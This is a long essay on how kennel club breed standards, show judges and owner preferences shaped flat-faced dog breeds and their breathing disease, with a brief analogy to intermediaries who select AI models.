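# Kennel club breed standards and selection by intermediaries, in dogs and in AI

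## How breed standards select dogs, and who decides

A dog breed is a population of dogs that look alike and, when bred with each other, have puppies that look like them. Kennel clubs, which register pedigree dogs and license dog shows, describe around 400 breeds worldwide (Proschowsky, Arendt and colleagues, *A new future for dog breeding*, 2025). Each breed has a breed standard, a written description of the ideal dog that show judges compare entrants against. Much of it concerns conformation, the dog's body shape and proportions. Breeders who want prizes choose parents that fit the standard, so over generations the breed moves towards whatever judges reward.

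Some breeds now have inherited diseases, or body shapes that cause disease, that benefit neither the dogs nor the people who live with them. Three terms help explain how this can happen. A selector is anyone whose choice decides which animals breed. An intermediary is a selector who stands between the producer and the end user and does not live with the result, such as a show judge. The end user is the person who takes the dog home. AI models have intermediaries too. A purchasing office or the operator of a public ranking can help decide which model succeeds without ever working with it.

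### The Victorian origin

People have kept distinct types of dog for thousands of years, but the breed as a uniform population with recorded ancestry dates from Victorian Britain. Worboys (2025), in *Breed Clubs and Associations*, traces it to agricultural shows, where judges of cattle and sheep used an animal's form as a measurable proxy for its function. Poultry and pigeon fanciers began borrowing the format in the 1840s, and by the 1860s judges at the new "fancy shows" considered only form. The first documented dog show took place in Newcastle in 1859.

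Exhibitors soon began to cheat. They dyed coats, had ears and tails surgically "corrected" and printed false details in catalogues. A group of self-described "true sportsmen" founded the Kennel Club (now the Royal Kennel Club) in 1873, mainly to stop this, and its stud book established each dog's identity and parentage. The new club wrote no breed standards. It left judges to define the ideal, and trusted competition and the market in stud fees to find the best dogs.

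Exhibitors complained of favouritism and ignorance, and enthusiasts for single breeds founded their own clubs to write down the ideal for each breed. The Dandie Dinmont terrier club took its 1876 standard from Walter Scott's description of a minor character's dogs in the novel *Guy Mannering*. The first mastiff club, founded in 1873, soon collapsed, with its committee accused of awarding prizes to one another's dogs. The Kennel Club took over writing standards only in 1950. By then, Worboys notes, rival clubs had competing standards for the same breed and had often produced exaggerated and unhealthy ones. In a preprint review, *What Should Dogs Look Like?*, Hekman, Barton and Hecht (2025) point out that severely shortened snouts did not exist before the Victorian period, and that some people at the time called such dogs "monstrosities".

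### From the written standard to the next litter

Today, who writes a breed standard depends on the country. In Britain, the Royal Kennel Club does. The Fédération Cynologique Internationale (FCI), which has 98 member countries, leaves each standard to the breed's country of origin. In the United States, individual breed clubs write and maintain the standards that American Kennel Club judges use. The same breed can therefore have different standards. The American standard for the English bulldog calls for an "extremely short" face, while the British and FCI standards call for a "relatively short" one.

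The wording of a standard is only part of how it selects dogs, and perhaps the smaller part. Proschowsky and colleagues argue that breeds have seldom become more extreme because someone rewrote the standard. More often, breeders and judges gradually came to interpret it differently. The German shepherd's standard describes a back that slopes "slightly downwards", and many German shepherds now have a much steeper one. They suggest an explanation from the study of animal behaviour, where an exaggerated version of a signal often draws a stronger response than the normal one. In a ring of nearly identical dogs, judges may notice and choose the one with the slightly shorter face or longer ears, and that exaggeration becomes the starting point for the next generation of entrants. They offer this as a possibility and cite no experiment on judges.

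The registry then limits which dogs can contribute to the breed. A closed registry admits only dogs whose parents are already in it. The Kennel Club closed its registry overall on 1 January 1971, though many breeds had been closed in practice for longer. A British rule still admits some dogs of unknown origin, and France keeps many breed registers open. Every dog carries two copies of each gene, and many inherited diseases appear only when both copies are faulty. In a closed population descended from few founders, parents share more and more ancestors, so puppies more often inherit the same faulty copy from both. The usual remedy is an outcross, a mating with an unrelated line or another breed to bring in new gene variants. But the registry's gatekeepers must agree to accept the offspring, and in the best-known Dalmatian case they refused for years.

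Few registered dogs become parents. *Modern pedigree dogs in the United Kingdom Kennel Club* (2025), by Joanna Ilska of the Kennel Club and colleagues, covers all 222 breeds that the club recognised, from 1990 to 2021. Averaged across breeds, 13.7% of registered dogs born between 2005 and 2015 became parents, and only 6.3% of males born in 2015 did. The most prolific male, an English springer spaniel, sired 381 litters and 2,286 puppies, while the median sire in his breed had one litter. Males bred this heavily are called popular sires, and The Kennel Club's *Popular sires* identifies them as the biggest contributor to inbreeding. The FCI recommended in 2010 that no sire should produce more than 5% of a breed's puppies over five years. The spaniel would have stayed within this limit, because his breed is so large that his peak share was 2.5%. In the 33 breeds with fewer than 20 litters in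 five years, every sire would exceed it.

The same analysis estimated judges' influence on breeding using the studbook number, which a dog earns by winning a qualifying award at a show, field trial or other club activity. About 5% of dogs had one, yet 48% of litters, averaged across breeds, had at least one parent with one. This influence is shrinking by 1.6% a year and is much weaker in popular breeds. The share of litters falls to 28% when every litter counts equally, and it is 4.3% in French bulldogs. The award is also not always for appearance, since field-trial champions are over-represented among the most-used Labradors and spaniels. The idea that judges apply the standard and so determine which dogs are bred therefore describes many breeds with small populations well, but it describes French bulldogs, the most fashionable flat-faced breed, poorly.

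### Who gains, who pays and who can see

Four parties have a stake in a mating, and only two of them usually decide anything about it.

| Party | Gains | Pays | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Food, shelter and care | Any pain, illness or early death that comes with its body | Its own discomfort, which it cannot report |
| Owner (the end user) | Companionship, and a dog of fairly predictable size, coat and temperament | The purchase price, vets' bills and distress | A puppy before buying, then the adult dog every day |
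| Breeder | Prizes, stud fees, puppy sales and standing among other breeders | The cost of keeping dogs, health tests and raising litters | The parents and their test results, and some of the puppies as adults |
| Judge | Standing, and influence over the breed | Little or nothing if the dog later falls ill | Shape, coat and movement on the day |

The last column matters most. Owners observe the dog for far longer than anyone else, but only after they have bought it, and they often misread what they see. Megens, in *When Looks Go Before Health*, a lecture to veterinarians, says that owners of flat-faced dogs frequently fail to recognise the signs of obstructed breathing, and wonders whether vets, too, have come to treat such problems as normal for the breed. Breeders can produce a great many puppies from a male before anyone knows how his own health will turn out. Vets typically diagnose the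 airway disease of flat-faced dogs by three or four years of age, while the most-used sires start breeding about seven months younger than the median sire in their breed.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a simple formula for how far selection moves a trait in one generation:

R = h²S

In the equation R = h²S, S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population they came from. R is the response, the average of the next generation minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation among individuals that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. If dogs differ in weight only because some eat more, h² is zero, and breeding from the heaviest does not make the next generation heavier. If h² is 0.5, the puppies keep, on average, half of their parents' advantage. LibreTexts'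 *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, an online textbook chapter, derives the equation from the resemblance between parents and offspring.

Genes rarely affect one trait only. When a breeder selects on trait X, any trait Y that shares genes with it moves as well, and this second movement is the correlated response:

CR_Y = (S_X ÷ σ_X) × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

The first term is the strength of selection on X, in units of its standard deviation σ_X. The h terms are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y. The genetic correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise X also raise Y. Multiplying by σ_Y converts the result to units of Y. Y can change even if nobody cares about it or measures it.

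In an imaginary breed with invented figures, the craniofacial ratio (muzzle length divided by cranial length, so a lower ratio means a flatter face) averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a heritability of 0.4. Judges like short faces, so breeders choose parents that average 0.25. The selection differential, S, is then −0.05, and the response to selection, R, is 0.4 × −0.05 = −0.02, so the next generation averages 0.28.

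Suppose the breed is also prone to a disease. Geneticists model the risk as a hidden scale called liability, which sums everything that pushes a dog towards illness, and a dog becomes ill when its liability passes a threshold. In this example, liability has a standard deviation of 1 and a heritability of 0.4, and 10% of the breed is ill at the start. The genetic correlation between muzzle ratio and liability is −0.5, so genes for a flatter face tend to raise the risk. The correlated response, which is the change in average liability after one generation, is (−0.05 ÷ 0.05) × √0.4 × √0.4 × −0.5 × 1 = +0.2. If liability follows a bell curve, that shift raises the share of sick dogs from 10% to about 14%. After five generations of equally strong selection, the muzzle ratio would be 0.20 and about 39% of dogs would be ill.

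The five-generation figure is less reliable than the one-generation figure. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on the equation, describes the response to selection as reasonably predictable over one generation but much less so over many, because selection changes the genetic variation it acts on. The assumed strength of selection is not excessive. If breeders chose their 6.3% of males on muzzle length alone, those males would average almost two standard deviations from the mean, and the example assumes only one.

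In *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*, Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026) used more than 4,000 breathing tests to estimate the heritability of breathing grade at 0.21 in bulldogs, 0.28 in pugs and 0.45 in French bulldogs. The genetic correlation between a worse breathing grade and narrowed nostrils was 0.59 in French bulldogs and close to zero in pugs. Nobody has published a genetic correlation between muzzle ratio and airway disease, so the −0.5 above is an assumption. Because breathing grade is heritable, breeders could improve it by choosing parents with better grades, as the three authors recommend. Breeders who want both flatter faces and better breathing may find that the two aims conflict, to the extent that the same genes affect both traits.

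### When an intermediary's choice harms the end user

Many intermediaries do no harm. A wine merchant who shares the customer's taste saves the customer trouble. Selection by an intermediary becomes dangerous when its criterion differs from the end user's interest, the end user cannot judge quality before buying, and the end user cannot easily go elsewhere. The conditions are dangerous together because buyers who could see a hidden defect would refuse the dog whatever the judge thought of it, and buyers who could easily leave would, in time, switch to a breeder with a better criterion.

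Pedigree dogs partly meet the first condition, since owners want a healthy companion but many also want the look that wins at shows. They clearly meet the second. Whether they meet the third is harder to judge. Buyers have left the kennel clubs in large numbers. Proschowsky and colleagues report that the Danish Kennel Club's share of newly registered dogs fell from 63.5% in 1994 to 31.8% in 2023. But a buyer set on a particular breed gets a dog from much the same ancestors with or without a pedigree certificate, and the paper also reports worrying health problems in designer crossbreeds and mixed breeds. If leaving the clubs has not brought buyers reliably healthier dogs, judges cannot be the only cause of the health problems.

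Economists call the first half of this trouble a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, but the agent has its own aims and knows things the principal cannot check. The mastiff committee is an example, since exhibitors relied on it for fair judging and its members were accused of serving their own interests. The puppy buyer's position is odder and in some ways worse, because buyers never appointed the judge, cannot dismiss one, and may not be clients at all in the judge's mind.

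The usual form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A judge can infer something about a sheepdog's working ability from its build as long as shepherds breed for work, because dogs that cannot do the job leave few puppies. When breeders select directly for build, the link between build and ability can weaken, as it has in several breeds. Border collies, Labradors and German shepherds have split into working lines and show lines, and selection in the show lines rests almost entirely on judges' preferences. Even honest and fair judges would not prevent the link from weakening, because they would still be assessing build rather than ability.

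Selecting dogs by health tests can also harm a breed. At the time of the 2025 pedigree analysis, the most-used living Labrador sire in Britain had no show or working title. His owners advertised him as clear of more than 200 single-gene conditions, most of which are irrelevant to Labradors, and he had 2,084 puppies before he was seven. The Kennel Club acknowledges that selection for any trait, including health, reduces genetic diversity. Few of the people who bought those puppies could have known that his test results had led to so much breeding that he had become a risk to the breed.

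## Flat-faced breeds and obstructed airways

Vets call flat-faced dogs brachycephalic, from the Greek for "short head". The best-known brachycephalic breeds are the pug, the English bulldog and the French bulldog. Many of these dogs have brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), in which soft tissue blocks the airway. Researchers have studied BOAS more closely than almost any other disease that comes from a dog's shape, so they can ask how much of the harm comes from the shape, and how much of the shape comes from breed standards and judges.

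### How a short skull blocks the airway

Breeding has shortened the bones of the face much more than the soft tissue inside it. *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (Packer, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) describes how this crowded tissue, which includes the tongue, the tonsils and the soft palate (the fleshy flap at the back of the roof of the mouth), increasingly blocks the larynx (the entrance to the windpipe) and the passage behind the nose as the puppy matures.

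The nose is crowded too. It contains turbinates, thin scrolls of bone covered in moist tissue. In a young flat-faced dog, the turbinates outgrow the middle of the face until their surfaces touch and impede airflow. Many of these dogs are also born with stenotic nostrils, which are narrow because the outer wing is malformed.

A dog with a narrow airway has to suck harder to draw in the same amount of air. This lowers the pressure inside the airway and pulls its soft walls inwards, much as a soft straw flattens when sucked hard. Over time the tonsils and small pouches in the larynx can turn outwards into the airway, and the cartilage of the larynx can collapse. Laryngeal collapse is the most serious of these changes, and dogs in its late stages have a poor outlook. The main site of the blockage varies by breed. Pugs are more prone to laryngeal collapse, and bulldogs more often have an abnormally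 narrow windpipe. Surgery can relieve the obstruction, but many dogs still do not breathe normally afterwards.

The obstruction affects most of what a dog does. Dogs cool themselves largely by evaporating water from the nose and mouth, so a dog that cannot move air freely overheats easily, and heatstroke can kill it. During exercise or excitement, the dog needs more air than its airway can deliver. Vets describe the worst affected dogs as having "little or no activity", because breathing takes all their effort. The obstruction continues during sleep. In an earlier study by Packer's group, owners reported snoring in every dog with BOAS and in 21% of dogs without it, and bulldogs can briefly stop breathing while asleep. The strong suction in the chest also damages the digestive tract, so many affected dogs gag, regurgitate or vomit. Signs are often severe by the age of one.

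### The genes behind the flat face

Marchant, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Canine Brachycephaly Is Associated with a Retrotransposon-Mediated Missplicing of SMOC2*, compared the skull shapes of 374 pedigree and mixed-breed dogs with their DNA. They traced much of the difference in facial shape to a short stretch of chromosome 1 that contains the gene SMOC2. In short-faced dogs, a piece of mobile DNA has inserted itself into this gene, causing cells to assemble the gene's instructions wrongly and produce far fewer of them. Two copies of the insertion shorten the face more than one does. According to the review *Exceptional Changes in Skeletal Anatomy under Domestication*, nearly all tested bulldog-type dogs carry two copies. Ilska and colleagues attribute 36% of the variation in facial length to SMOC2.

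At least two other genes contribute. A variant of BMP3 is common among small short-faced breeds. A variant of DVL2 gives the English bulldog, the French bulldog and the Boston terrier their short, kinked tails, and *Canine DVL2 variant contributes to brachycephalic phenotype and caudal vertebral anomalies* (Niskanen, Reunanen and colleagues, 2021) links it to the short skull as well. *BOAS in the Boston Terrier* (Tomlinson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) describes a genetic study in which every English and French bulldog had two copies of the DVL2 variant, and 94% of the copies of the gene in Boston terriers were the variant.

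Breeders cannot select against a variant that every dog in a breed carries, so they can remove it only by an outcross. Some breeds also vary very little in muzzle length. The longest-muzzled Japanese chin that Packer and colleagues measured had a craniofacial ratio of 0.13, and their model put its risk of BOAS at 83%. Finland's food authority recommends a ratio of at least 0.33. *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* (Lilja-Maula, Mäki and colleagues, 2024) found that only 13 of 246 dogs in the breeding tests reached it.

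### How much of the disease the shape explains

To find out whether flatter faces bring more disease, Packer and colleagues measured 700 dogs of 97 breeds brought to the Royal Veterinary College's referral hospital near London for any complaint. They used a soft tape measure so that breeders and owners could repeat the measurements at home. They classed 70 dogs as having BOAS, half from a formal diagnosis based on an examination under anaesthetic and half from the owner's answers about the dog's breathing combined with a measurement of its nostrils. More than 80% of dogs with a ratio below 0.1 had the syndrome, compared with none of those with a ratio of 0.5 or more.

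A referral hospital sees unusually ill dogs, so the team repeated the work on 154 short-faced dogs from outside it, 79% of them from breeders. A vet examined each dog before and after a five-minute walk and judged that 59 had BOAS. The two samples gave almost the same curve. For a dog of unspecified breed with a neck 20 cm round, the predicted risk at a ratio of 0.1 was 69% in the hospital sample and 68% in the other, and at a ratio of 0.2 it was 31% and 32%. In the hospital sample, a muzzle longer by a tenth of the cranial length therefore meant roughly a fifth of the odds of BOAS (about 0.45 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1).

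The agreement between the samples is reassuring because the hospital study was partly circular. Narrow nostrils, which tend to accompany flat faces, were part of the definition of the disease for half of that study's cases. The vet in the second study made a clinical judgement and did not need to apply a nostril cut-off. However, both studies included exceptions, in total 47 dogs with ratios below 0.2 that appeared to be free of the syndrome. Thicker necks raised the risk in both samples, and excess weight raised it in the second.

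The relationship is much weaker among dogs of the same breed. In *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)*, Liu, Troconis and colleagues (2017) examined 189 pugs, 214 French bulldogs and 201 English bulldogs. They used respiratory functional grading, which involves listening to a dog's breathing before and after brief exercise. Grade 0 means no signs, grade 1 means mild noise that does not limit the dog, grade 2 means the dog needs veterinary attention, and grade 3 means it struggles to exercise or breathe. They then built a separate statistical model for each breed, starting with eleven possible predictors, to distinguish grades 2 and 3 from grades 0 and 1.

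The craniofacial ratio dropped out of the models for pugs and English bulldogs, and it was not statistically significant in the French bulldog model. By contrast, moderately or severely narrowed nostrils multiplied the odds of clinical disease by 4.6 in pugs and 5.6 in French bulldogs. The models accounted for 48% of the variation in disease among pugs and 37% in each of the bulldog breeds, but they included sex, weight and neutering as well as shape. The same predictors accounted for only 20% to 26% of the variation when the team tested them against whole-body plethysmography, which records a dog's breathing in a closed chamber.

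Part of the reason is measurement error. Two trained people who measured the same pug disagreed about its ratio by 19% on average, and by over 22% for French bulldogs. An average pug's muzzle is only about 1.2 cm long, so an error of two millimetres changes the ratio considerably. The other reason is that pugs all have very short muzzles, with an average ratio of 0.11, far below the 0.30 of the imaginary breed in the earlier example. A trait that hardly varies within a breed cannot explain much of the difference in health between its members, even if it is the reason so many of them are ill. All four French bulldogs in the study with ratios above 0.3 had grade 0, but four dogs are too few to show much.

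Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the grading to 898 dogs of fourteen other breeds in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*. Only 10.9% of Pekingese and 17.4% of Japanese chins had grade 0, proportions statistically indistinguishable from those of the three popular breeds. No Maltese or Pomeranian had clinically significant disease. Across all the dogs, the craniofacial ratio alone accounted for about 16% of the variation between dogs with grade 0 and the rest. This means the average risk predicted from the ratio was only 16 percentage points higher for dogs with obstructed breathing than for the others. Adding nostril width and body condition raised the share of variation explained to about 20%.

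The King Charles spaniel (not the better-known Cavalier) is the hardest breed to explain by muzzle length alone. Its average ratio was 0.05, flatter than the average pug, yet 40% of the breed had grade 0. The Pekingese is also extremely flat-faced, but grade 0 was only about a quarter as common in that breed. Something else must separate these breeds, and Tomlinson and colleagues suggest looking at internal anatomy, airway tissue and genes. One candidate is a variant of the gene ADAMTS3. It is associated with obstructed airways in the Norwich terrier, which does not have a short skull, and is also common in English and French bulldogs.

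Together, the three studies support the claim that below about half the cranial length, a shorter muzzle makes BOAS more likely, and that the risk climbs steeply for the flattest faces. But the ratio poorly predicts which individual pug or Pekingese will be ill, and most of the variation between dogs remains unexplained. The percentages also come from different measures, since Liu and colleagues counted mild noise as healthy, while Tomlinson and colleagues counted it as a sign of disease. Tomlinson and colleagues also left out the three popular breeds, whose inclusion would probably have strengthened the link with muzzle length. Their volunteers came largely from shows and health-testing days, and nobody has validated the grading against plethysmography in most of the breeds they studied.

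Estimates of how common the disease is also depend on which dogs are tested. Between 51% and 65% of the dogs in Liu's three breeds had grade 2 or 3. In later tests under the official British scheme, Ilska and colleagues found 16% in French bulldogs, 19% in English bulldogs and 20% in pugs. They think the true figures are higher, because owners of badly affected dogs may be less likely to volunteer them. Some of the fall may still be real, since only 17% of the pugs in the later tests were obese, compared with 61% in Liu's sample.

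### Eyes, skin, spine, birth and length of life

BOAS is only one of the disorders that come with the shape. Dental problems and eye disease are common in flat-faced breeds, and Marchant and colleagues note that eye injuries, like breathing trouble, correlate closely with the shortness of the skull. Skin, like the tissue in the throat, can be excessive for the dog's skeleton, and the surplus forms folds that can become inflamed. The DVL2 variant, which shortens the tail, contributes to malformed tail vertebrae. In the Cavalier King Charles spaniel and the Chihuahua, the short, rounded skull can compress the brain and lead to syringomyelia, a painful neurological disease in which fluid-filled cavities form in the spinal cord. Difficult births are another recognised problem in flat-faced breeds. Breeding for easier breathing would help with some of the digestive and sleep problems, but not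 necessarily with the other disorders.

Flat-faced breeds also appear to live shorter lives. Liu and colleagues cite older research that put the gap at about three years compared with longer-skulled breeds of similar size. They think BOAS and its effects account for much of the gap, but this is a judgement, since they did not measure lifespan themselves. They also point out that some elderly dogs of the high-risk breeds breathe normally.

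Average age at death can be misleading for breeds that have recently become popular. When a breed's numbers rise quickly, most living members are young, so a large share of the dogs that die in any given year will be young too. The average can then be very low even if puppies of that breed have a normal life expectancy. A fair comparison would calculate the risk of death at each age, or follow dogs from birth, and would adjust for body size, since large dogs generally die younger.

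### What the standards ask for

Packer and colleagues compiled the wording on muzzles in British and American standards as it stood in 2015. In the table, the "stop" is the point between the eyes where the muzzle meets the forehead.

| Breed | British standard | American standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pug | "relatively short, blunt, square" | "short, blunt, square, but not upfaced" |
| French bulldog | "relatively short" nose | "extremely short" nose |
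| Pekingese | "must be evident, but may be relatively short and wide" | "very flat, broad, and well filled-in below the eyes" |
| Boston terrier | "relatively short, square, wide" | "not exceeding in length approximately one-third of the length of the skull" |
| Shih Tzu | "of ample width, square, short" | ideally "no longer than 1 inch from tip of nose to stop" |

The only numbers in the table are upper limits. The American standard for the Boston terrier set a maximum muzzle length but no numerical minimum. The Council of Europe had proposed limits on shortness in 1995, and Packer and colleagues hoped that their risk estimates would help kennel clubs set them.

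The British wording is milder partly because the Royal Kennel Club substantially revised the standards for the pug and the two bulldogs in 2009, to discourage exaggerated features, and has amended them since. Ilska and colleagues say the effect on the dogs is unclear. As an example of how little such wording can achieve, they note that the British standard for the French bulldog has asked for "well-opened nostrils" since the early 1990s, but only 6% of the French bulldogs that assessors examined had open nostrils.

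### Did standards and judges shorten the face?

The best historical evidence concerns the English bulldog. People originally bred it to attack bulls for sport, and it was muscular and athletic, broadly like a modern Staffordshire bull terrier. *English Bulldogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Skipper et al., 2022) describes how breeders remade it as a show dog. During the 1890s, under the influence of the new breed standard and show-ring fashion, the bulldog rapidly acquired a shorter face, a protruding lower jaw, a heavier build and bowed forelegs. Critics at the time called the new dogs "delicate" and "degenerate", and complained of short lives, skin disease, difficult births and poor tolerance of heat and exercise.

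Modern measurements give a rough idea of how much the bulldog's muzzle has shortened. In Packer's hospital sample, the median ratio was 0.50 for Staffordshire bull terriers and 0.22 for English bulldogs. The Staffordshire is an imperfect stand-in for the old bulldog, since it has also been bred for shows. Still, the timing and direction of the change fit the idea that exhibitors and judges produced it. The written standard and show-ring fashion acted together, and the historical record does not show how much either one alone would have changed the dogs.

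The evidence for later decades is weaker. Several works state that flat faces have kept getting flatter. *That brachycephalic look* dates the shortening in breeds such as the English bulldog, French bulldog and Boston terrier to the past 50 to 100 years. *Premature closure of the caudal calvarial midline suture is associated with scaphocephaly* says the boxer's face has shortened relative to its braincase since the late nineteenth century. *Use of Morphometric Mapping to Characterise Symptomatic Chiari-Like Malformation* describes the Cavalier's muzzle as becoming "fashionably shorter" within a decade. All three cite earlier research for the trend.

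Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra (2018), in *Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs*, used measurements of dated museum skulls to check whether twelve kinds of dog had changed over time. Only the St Bernard, with 72 skulls from 1885 to 2012, showed statistically significant change. Its skull became taller, its palate broader and its muzzle more upturned, as accounts of the breed's history had suggested. The 17 French bulldog skulls, from 1933 to 1995, and the 13 boxer skulls, from 1928 to 2004, showed no statistically significant change.

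French bulldogs may have changed despite this result. With 17 skulls, only a large and steady change would stand out from the ordinary differences between dogs. Bull terriers failed the same test, although their measurements clearly show the skull bending over the century. The French bulldog data covered the length and breadth of the whole skull and the length of its base, but did not isolate the muzzle. The series also begins in 1933, four decades after breeders had transformed the English bulldog, one of the French bulldog's ancestors. If most of the shortening happened before then, these skulls would not show it.

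A better test of the standards would compare skulls of one breed bred under different ideals, and the Newfoundland comes closest to providing one. Breeders in England selected it for a domed skull, whereas Swiss breeders preferred a more natural head. The Swiss skulls that Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra measured did not become higher over about a century, as one would expect if breeders' ideals drive the change. But they measured only eight Swiss skulls and no English ones.

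Few French bulldogs now have a prizewinning parent. Ilska and colleagues report that 56.1% of those recently registered in Britain had a coat colour the breed standard does not recognise. Less selection by judges does not seem to have made these dogs healthier. French bulldogs of unrecognised colours had 1.9 times the odds of clinical BOAS of those in standard colours, and for pugs the figure was 3.6 times. The colours themselves are unlikely to be the cause, since black is standard in pugs but not in French bulldogs. Ilska and colleagues suspect that breeders of these dogs select less for health, or that the few who volunteer for testing are unrepresentative.

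Victorian exhibitors may well have given these breeds their flat faces, and the gene variants responsible are now so common that a puppy inherits them even if its parents were never shown.

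## The French bulldog boom and what owners want

Flat faces persist in dogs whose parents never entered a show ring, so somebody other than the judges must want them. If owners would choose healthier dogs when offered them, judges and breeders bear most of the blame, but if owners seek out the flat face, the end users are selecting for it too. The French bulldog is a good test case because its numbers have risen and fallen greatly.

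### The rise, the peak and the fall

The French bulldog ranked 64th in the American Kennel Club's registry twenty-five years ago, according to AP's *French bulldog frenzy may be cooling in US* (2026). It ranked first for the fourth year running in the 2025 figures, according to the club's *Je t’aime Once Again* (2026).

In Britain, French bulldogs overtook Labradors for the first time in early 2018, when the Kennel Club registered 8,403 French bulldog puppies and 7,409 Labradors in three months (Your Dog's *French Bulldogs are now the UK's most popular breed* (2018)). Registrations fell by 8% in the first half of 2019. MRCVSonline's *New figures show fall in popularity of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs* describes this as the first dip for such breeds in almost a decade. Registrations then climbed to 54,074 in 2021, when many households bought dogs during the pandemic. By 2024 the Kennel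 Club registered only 13,789 French bulldogs (*Quarterly Registration Statistics for the Utility Group*). The veterinary charity PDSA (2026) gives 7,750 for 2025, which is 86% below the 2021 peak, and 1,400 for the first three months of 2026, down 37% on the year before.

French bulldog registrations more than doubled from 21,470 in 2016 before they fell. Simpson (2026), in *Is message finally hitting home?*, reports a 64% fall between 2016 and 2025 and describes the decline as continuous, but comparing only those two years hides the boom. Simpson's figures do show that the recent drop goes beyond a general decline in pedigree dogs, since French bulldog registrations fell by 44% from 2024 to 2025 while all registrations fell by 15%.

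### Dogs outside the registry

Kennel club registrations count only the dogs that breeders choose to register, whereas Denmark requires owners to enter every dog in a national database. *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* (2025), a survey of 452 French bulldog owners, reports that 1,531 French bulldogs were added to the database in 2024, and only 165 of them (11%) had a Danish Kennel Club pedigree.

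British evidence is less direct. *Dog breeds and conformations in the UK in 2019* (O'Neill, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 2.2 million dogs under the care of vets. French bulldogs made up 3.0% of all the dogs but 7.0% of those under a year old, more than any other breed. The records do not show which dogs had a pedigree, but they allow a rough estimate of the share outside the registry. The study's sample planning assumed a national population of 8 million dogs. If the clinics were typical of that population, the UK had about 57,000 French bulldogs under a year old at the end of 2019. The Kennel Club was then registering perhaps 31,000 a year, judging by the figure for early 2018 and the 8% fall that followed. On those assumptions, close to half of the puppies were unregistered. The true share could be lower, since puppies may be more likely than older dogs to see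 a vet.

The recent fall in registrations could therefore mean fewer French bulldogs, fewer breeders registering them, or both. The American Kennel Club registered about 54,000 French bulldogs in 2025, half as many as in 2023, and a spokesperson told AP that some breeders may choose not to engage with the club. The Royal Kennel Club cautions, in Vet Times' *Genetic bottlenecks* (2026), that its figures do not describe the whole British dog population. A fall of 86% in four years is hard to explain only by breeders not registering their dogs, but only a new count of puppies at vets' clinics would show how much of the fall reflects fewer dogs.

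### Who would put the standard before health?

Judges have little influence on a market like this, but their views still show whether an intermediary's priorities differ from an owner's. For *Awareness, experiences, and opinions by owners, breeders, show judges, and veterinarians*, Åsbjer, Hedhammar and Engdahl (2024) surveyed these four groups in Sweden in autumn 2021. They asked whether following the breed standard was important when choosing dogs to breed from, even if the standard can be associated with health problems.

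| Group | Respondents | Response rate | Yes | Partly | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show judges | 118 | 41.7% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 32.2% | 8.5% |
| Breeders | 1,551 | 24.8% | 16.6% | 21.3% | 55.5% | 6.6% |
| Owners | 1,602 | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 57.1% | 15.5% |
| Veterinarians | 557 | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 91.2% | 1.4% |

The response rates are based on the original mailing lists. The team later moved some people to a different group because of their answers, such as owners who turned out to be breeders.

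Among judges, 59.3% answered "yes" or "partly", meaning they put at least some weight on the standard despite the health risk, compared with 37.9% of breeders, 27.5% of owners and 7.4% of vets. This order is consistent with judges caring more than owners about appearance. However, fewer than a third of judges answered "yes", and about as many disagreed outright.

Of the 118 judges, 114 had bred dogs themselves and 110 owned dogs, which complicates the idea of the judge as an intermediary who never lives with the result. Breeding experience alone also cannot explain why judges were more attached to the standard than other breeders were. The reason may be judging itself, or the kind of breeder who becomes a judge.

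The dogs that judges see could be part of the reason. Of the 62 judges who had assessed flat-faced dogs in 2019, 17 said they had come across one with health problems related to its shape. Of the 423 vets who had treated such dogs that year, 401 said the same. The sickest dogs probably go to the clinic and stay away from shows, so judges and vets generalise from different parts of the breed.

The table is seriously limited as evidence of what buyers of flat-faced dogs want, because only 465 of the owners had a French bulldog, English bulldog, pug or Boston terrier, and only 137 of the breeders bred one. The rest were mostly giving opinions about other people's dogs. Breeders of the four breeds were less willing than other breeders to accept a ban on breeding from individual dogs whose noses are short enough to raise the risk of illness (54.7% compared with 87.5%). Among owners of these breeds,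 88.2% of those who had lived with an affected dog would accept such a ban, compared with 68.7% of those who had not. Response rates were also low, and people with strong views on flat-faced dogs may have been more likely to reply.

### Would owners choose a longer muzzle?

People's opinions about breed standards are only indirect evidence of which puppies they would choose. Two groups of researchers studied this more directly by showing people pictures of dogs with different faces, and their results seem to conflict.

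Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty versus the beast*, used an AI image generator and photo-editing software to make three versions each of a French bulldog, a pug and an English bulldog. One version had the shape now typical of the breed, one was less extreme, with a longer muzzle and tail and shallower skin folds, and one was more extreme. The team asked 4,899 people in the UK to rate each image from 1 to 10 on how happy it made them, how attractive, healthy and ethically bred the dog looked, and how much they would like to own it.

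The less extreme version of each breed scored highest on every question. The French bulldog's average attractiveness score was 5.28 for the less extreme version, 3.16 for the typical one and 2.14 for the most extreme. People who owned or had owned a purebred flat-faced dog gave higher scores overall but ranked the images in the same order. Among these owners, the gap between the less extreme and typical versions was larger for the French bulldog (6.84 and 4.67) than for the pug (6.47 and 5.29) or the English bulldog (5.99 and 5.19).

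Bognár, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) found a preference in the other direction in *Selective attraction to shorter muzzles in dogs*. They took profile photographs of 14 mongrels with medium-length heads and digitally altered only the muzzle, making it 5% or 15% longer or shorter. Their 780 respondents (763 analysed) saw all four versions of each dog together and picked the one they liked most. Respondents chose a shortened muzzle 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

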